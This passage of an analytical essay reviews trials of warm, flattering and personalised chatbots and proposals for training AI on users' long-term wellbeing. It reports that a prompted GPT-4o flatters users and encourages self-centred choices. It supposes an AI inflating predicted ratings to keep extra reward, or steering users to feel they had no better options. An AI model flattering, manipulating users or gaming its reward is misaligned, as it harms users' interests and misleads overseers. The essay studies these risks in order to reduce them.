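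| Swing | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2, allowed |

Kanwal and Tran are wrong to describe the limit on each gap as a limit on the speed of change. In the last row, the man's rating drops by 2 in a single month, yet the plan passes because the rating is never more than 1 away from the baseline. A limit on speed would have to compare each month's rating with the previous month's.

Any lasting change, however small and welcome, will eventually use up a fixed budget. If the gradual fall continues for a sixth month at 5, for example, the sum reaches 4.5 and breaks the limit. Yet lasting changes are the ones most worth having if people adapt to everything else. Designers could give the AI a larger budget for longer periods, or stop counting a change once the person has confirmed that she wants to keep it.

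Comparing expected preferences can also hide large effects. If a plan has an even chance of moving the man to 3 or to 9, his expected rating is still 6 and the measured gap is zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would show the effect.

These limits also don't distinguish helping someone quit smoking from getting someone else addicted, if both changes are the same size. Kanwal and Tran add other conditions. For example, an AI shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and people should endorse how things went when they look back. The condition on beliefs would rule out telling the woman that nobody her age is free of pain. Requiring people's later endorsement has the same weakness as letting Bob decide after his conversion.

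### Choosing the baseline path

Kanwal and Tran accept that the obvious baseline, what would happen if the AI did nothing, fails for addiction. Suppose a man's craving for alcohol would rise from 5 to 6, 7 and 8 without the AI. An assistant that held it at 5 would create gaps of 1, 2 and 3, breaking the limit on each gap and using 6 of its budget. An assistant that did nothing while he drank more would use none. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the AI might be compared with a human tutor. For the drinker, the comparison could be with a good doctor, but choosing the doctor largely decides what the man should come to want.

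Designers could instead keep people close to their own past values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when assistants pull their users towards a slightly outdated record of what they value while society keeps changing. In the long run, a user trails behind the values that suit current conditions by

lag = speed of social change × (*α* + *λ*) ÷ (*λ* × *w*)

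Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast the user learns from her surroundings. With *w* = 0.05 and no pull, the lag is 20 times the speed of change. With *α* and *λ* both at 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 times that speed. If the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 times. In simulations, users whose assistants pulled strongly also took longer to recover after a sudden change in conditions.

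The model assumes that people do better the more closely their values match current conditions. Sen's poor man is a reason to doubt this, since his values match his conditions and he is still deprived. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but their formula doesn't distinguish resistance from lag.

The choice of baseline also determines what counts as influencing the woman with the injured hand. If nobody mentions surgery, she will probably continue not to miss the use of her hand. With that baseline, an assistant influences her by telling her about the operation but not by keeping quiet. But if the baseline is how her wishes would develop if she could talk to a well-informed friend, an assistant that keeps quiet influences her by holding her back.

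## What trials of AI systems show about short-term and lasting benefit

Most of the assistants discussed so far have been hypothetical. Since 2025, researchers have run trials in which people talk to real chatbots for days or weeks and report how they feel. The trials are short and several of the models are now old, but they show people getting used to an AI.

### A friendly chatbot over four weeks

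In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the best models even then. The researchers adjusted its internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and tried to build a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether they discussed personal problems or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

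After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and the rest came from people finding the cold ones more engaging, with ratings rising by 0.19 points a session. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

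The background model predicts both movements. If people begin with a reference point between the two kinds of chatbot, a warm one feels like a gain at first and a cold one like a loss, and both feelings fade as each person's reference point moves towards the chatbot they have. But a scale shift would produce the same ratings. The trial also ended too soon to show where the warm chatbot's lead would settle. If the lead kept falling by the same amount each session, it would be gone about 11 sessions after the trial ended, but if it shrank by a fixed proportion each session, some of it would last for months.

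### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but someone addicted to a drug may want it more and more while enjoying it less. Liking is close to experienced utility, and wanting is close to decision utility.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over. Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on this measure than users of the cold ones. Sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones, while people's sense that the AI understood them declined. The warm versions also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in the future by 6 points.

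At the end of the study, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. This was about twice the share in a separate study where people had talked to it only once, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

Some of this evidence for wanting is weaker than it looks. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose a paid task as well as a chatbot. Losing the task may explain part of the general rise, but not the difference between the warm and cold versions. Because the researchers paid participants, the trial also can't show who would have come back without pay.

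Kirk and colleagues also classed 23 per cent of people as showing signs of dependence, because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. But wanting rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would have shown both if the two changes were unrelated. Comparing warm and cold versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

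Despite this attachment, people who used warm and cold versions had the same emotional health on average after four weeks, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations, and their loneliness and social ties did not clearly differ. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect also faded. Those who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but about the same as people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Their conversations therefore probably did no harm but took up time they could have spent on something better.

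### What a first session overvalues

Chatbot training commonly relies on ratings of single conversations or replies, when warmth appeals to people most. Suppose a developer can either make a chatbot warmer or make another change that people would find 5 points more engaging in every session. Based on this trial, warmth would add 11 points in the first session, but less than 5 by about the eighteenth, when the other change would become the more engaging option.

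Even a four-week trial could lead the developer to choose warmth, because its total would still be higher, at about 150 points to 100. If warmth then kept adding 4 points a session, the other change would catch up after about 70 sessions in all, or 14 weeks of weekday use. Counting how often people return wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake, because people can keep coming back to something they enjoy less than they did.

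Attachment and engagement were highest with a moderately warm version of Llama. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unadjusted Llama to the moderately warm version. We would expect this if developers were selecting for first impressions, but they may also have had other reasons for making models friendlier.

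### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 60 per cent of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People were least likely to follow advice on problems they considered very severe, but 62 per cent still did.

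The advice had no measurable lasting benefit compared with chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a measure that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, but in their discussion they write that the conversations temporarily boosted it. Both can be true, because the first statement compares advice with conversations about hobbies, while the second compares people with how they felt beforehand. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the boost came from the AI.

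People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, and people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Two or three weeks is also a short time for advice to work. Someone who starts applying for jobs because a chatbot suggested it may have had only rejections by then. The result is evidence against a quick and lasting improvement in mood, but it provides little evidence about benefits that take months to arrive.

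### Does flattery raise the standard for friends?

An AI could also change how its users judge other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. All three AIs were the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with different instructions, and the flattering one affirmed whatever the user thought.

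People who used the flattering AI were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the flattering AI's users didn't feel significantly less understood by them.

In the background model, this looks like a rise in *r*, the standard by which people judge their friends, while *x*, the company they have, stays the same. People who talked to the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points for those who talked to the flattering AI. In another of the group's experiments, people who had just talked to a flattering AI expected that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort.

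But *x* may have fallen too. The flattering AI gave more self-centred advice, and people said they were more likely to act on it. Someone who followed that advice in a quarrel may have made the quarrel worse. People also felt less need to talk a problem through with a friend after discussing it with that AI, so they may have spent as many hours with friends but talked less intimately. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that flattery makes people blame the other person in a conflict. They found no such effect, but they measured it only after a single conversation.

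A shifted reference point probably explains part of the fall in satisfaction, but the trial doesn't show how much. Its statistical analysis attributes 41 per cent of the fall to the smaller lead of people over AI. That lead, though, depends partly on how well people feel their friends understand them, which would correlate with social satisfaction even if nobody compared friends with chatbots.

A better test would take the flattering AI away. If people's satisfaction had fallen because their standards had risen, it should recover as those standards came back down. It would probably stay low for longer if people had damaged their friendships.

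The effect may also be smaller for newer models in ordinary use, since the researchers told the model they tested to flatter. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

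### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of taking AI away from ordinary ChatGPT users. They paid 625 Americans to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning each person to do so for two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

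People who stopped using AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also saw more people in person, and the gap between the groups in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. They didn't work noticeably more or less. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

Their satisfaction with social contact rose by 0.14 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. We would expect a change in this direction if AI had raised their standards for human company. But they were also seeing more people, so the company itself had changed.

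Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The difference showed no sign of fading, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered the last survey. Those who had stopped for two weeks also said they were still using AI less, although the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. The trial therefore can't separate a lasting effect of the break from the effect of continuing to use less AI.

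Giving up AI did not clearly change people's mood or broader psychological wellbeing. This result gives little reason for an assistant with a hedonic target to suggest that a user take a question to a colleague. The reason would be stronger if the assistant were designed to treat friendship as good in itself.

### Memory, habit and deliberate use

An AI that remembers its user might keep its appeal for longer. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. One group's AI received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a survey, and a third's had no information about its users.

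People's views of how competent and useful the AI was, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation, though personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. These results broadly fit the earlier trials. Memory made no difference to how engaging people found Kirk and colleagues' chatbots, and personal information raised wellbeing at follow-up by only 0.05 in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues. The DeepMind trial would probably have missed an effect that small, because it was planned with about 1,140 people to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations. Since everyone had an AI, some of the change over the five days may reflect people getting used to the study.

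The longest follow-up so far comes from a survey rather than a trial. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

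People who used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use scored higher on all four measures. The strongest link was with self-knowledge, with a correlation of 0.36 according to 虎嗅网's Chinese summary, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Even if this link were entirely causal, deliberate use would account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in self-knowledge. It may not be causal at all, because people who know themselves well probably use most things more deliberately.

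Over the six months, only participants' sense of capability changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. According to another summary, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), the fall was not linked to how much people used Claude, and people who increased their use felt slightly more capable. Yet in interviews about skills, 80 per cent of participants said they had improved a skill or gained a new one. People may feel less capable even while learning more if they now compare themselves with AI. But some participants, especially younger ones, also said they were losing skills, and the survey had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI.

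### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Ordinary training on approval would continue for tasks such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, the user would pick a role for the AI: a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with her, or a coach that challenges her when it matters. The AI would briefly explain any disagreement, and she could overrule it or change its role.

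In their example, someone keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes her back. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true each time. After two months of such answers, she may wish she had faced the facts sooner, a problem that rating each answer on its own would not reveal.

Of the three ways Anderson and colleagues describe to build a better signal, the easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to show that these features predict outcomes people care about. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that people later regret less, which means waiting weeks for each result.

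Between these, a second model could learn to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. For example, it could predict how she will rate her decision from 0 to 10 a month later, and the AI's reward for each reply would be the change in that prediction.

| | Predicted or actual rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 5 | |
| The AI reassures her | 4 | −1 |
| It asks what evidence she has | 7 | +3 |
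| It suggests that she ask him directly | 8 | +1 |
| She gives her actual rating a month later | 6 | −2 |

The rewards add up to 1, the actual rating minus the first prediction. The AI can't raise its total just by inflating the predictions, because the last step subtracts any excess. This method, called potential-based shaping, gives the AI feedback on every reply without changing which overall behaviour scores best. But if she never answers the follow-up, the last step is missing, and an AI that inflated the predictions would keep the extra points.

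The method reduces the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many replies affected a distant outcome. Small effects are hard to detect by direct comparison. If people's ratings of their decisions have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial needs about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point effect, and about 6,300 in each for a 0.1-point effect. A large provider could test a new version of its AI on that many people, but it couldn't do so for every sentence.

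Shaping doesn't help decide which outcome to reward. Regret may be a better choice than a mood score taken later, since someone can get used to a new job and still be glad she took it. But an AI could reduce regret by persuading people that they had no better options, so it would still need limits on how it influences people.

### Noise, privacy and paternalism

Critics may object that data from follow-ups weeks later is too noisy to train on and that collecting it invites surveillance. In response, Anderson and colleagues would collect as little as possible, only from people who agree, and use it for testing before training. They also point out that providers already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives too, without anyone checking it against later outcomes.

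This addresses the problem of privacy better than the problem of noise. Zhao and colleagues lost 29 per cent of their participants by the last survey, and Anthropic's second survey covered 28 per cent of the people in its first. If people who regret an AI's advice are more likely to stop using it or to ignore its questions, the answers left for training would make the advice look better than it was. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95 per cent of their participants by paying more for the second session, which would be expensive with millions of users.

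Another worry is paternalism, since any measure of long-term wellbeing favours some values over others. To address this, Anderson and colleagues rely on letting users choose the AI's role and overrule it, and on telling them what each mode is meant to achieve. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want those audited too. But the people who most need a coach may prefer a flattering AI, as most people did when Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice.

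Some developers might prefer to add a coaching button without changing how the model is trained. Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained for approval would keep undermining such features. That is plausible, but in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, instructions alone made GPT-4o challenging for at least three weeks. A trial could compare a model instructed to coach with one trained on later outcomes. Kirk and colleagues' finding that people came to like colder chatbots gives some hope that users would keep using either.

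### Weeks are not years

| Study | AI | People | Time from start to last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Language model with or without personal information | 992 | 5 days |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2,302 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 1,364 | 3 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, adjusted | 2,028 | 4 weeks |
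| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT and other assistants, blocked | 625 | 5 weeks |
| Anthropic (survey) | Claude | 2,192, then 624 | 6 months |

These trials could detect a novelty effect that wears off within a month, but not the slower adaptation found in panel surveys. After four weeks, a benefit would have shrunk by only about 8 per cent if it faded as fast as the boost from marriage, and by about 2 per cent if it faded as slowly as the drop in wellbeing after widowhood. Both declines are too small for any of these trials to distinguish from no decline.

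The trials also tested talking to an AI, or going without it, rather than large improvements in people's lives. No trial let an AI relieve someone's chronic pain or manage her money for a year. People may soon tire of a chatbot's jokes but still benefit for decades from an operation it helped them arrange.

Over several years, the AI itself would change. Someone who gets a better assistant every year may come to expect the improvement and be irritated by an older model that once delighted her. Her friends would also have assistants, and if they all stopped calling one another for advice, a trial that gave an AI to people who don't know each other would miss most of the effect.

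A provider could learn more by giving a new assistant to randomly chosen towns a few years before others and surveying people in both groups every few months. It would be hard to keep the comparison valid for that long, because people in the waiting towns could sign up for another company's assistant.
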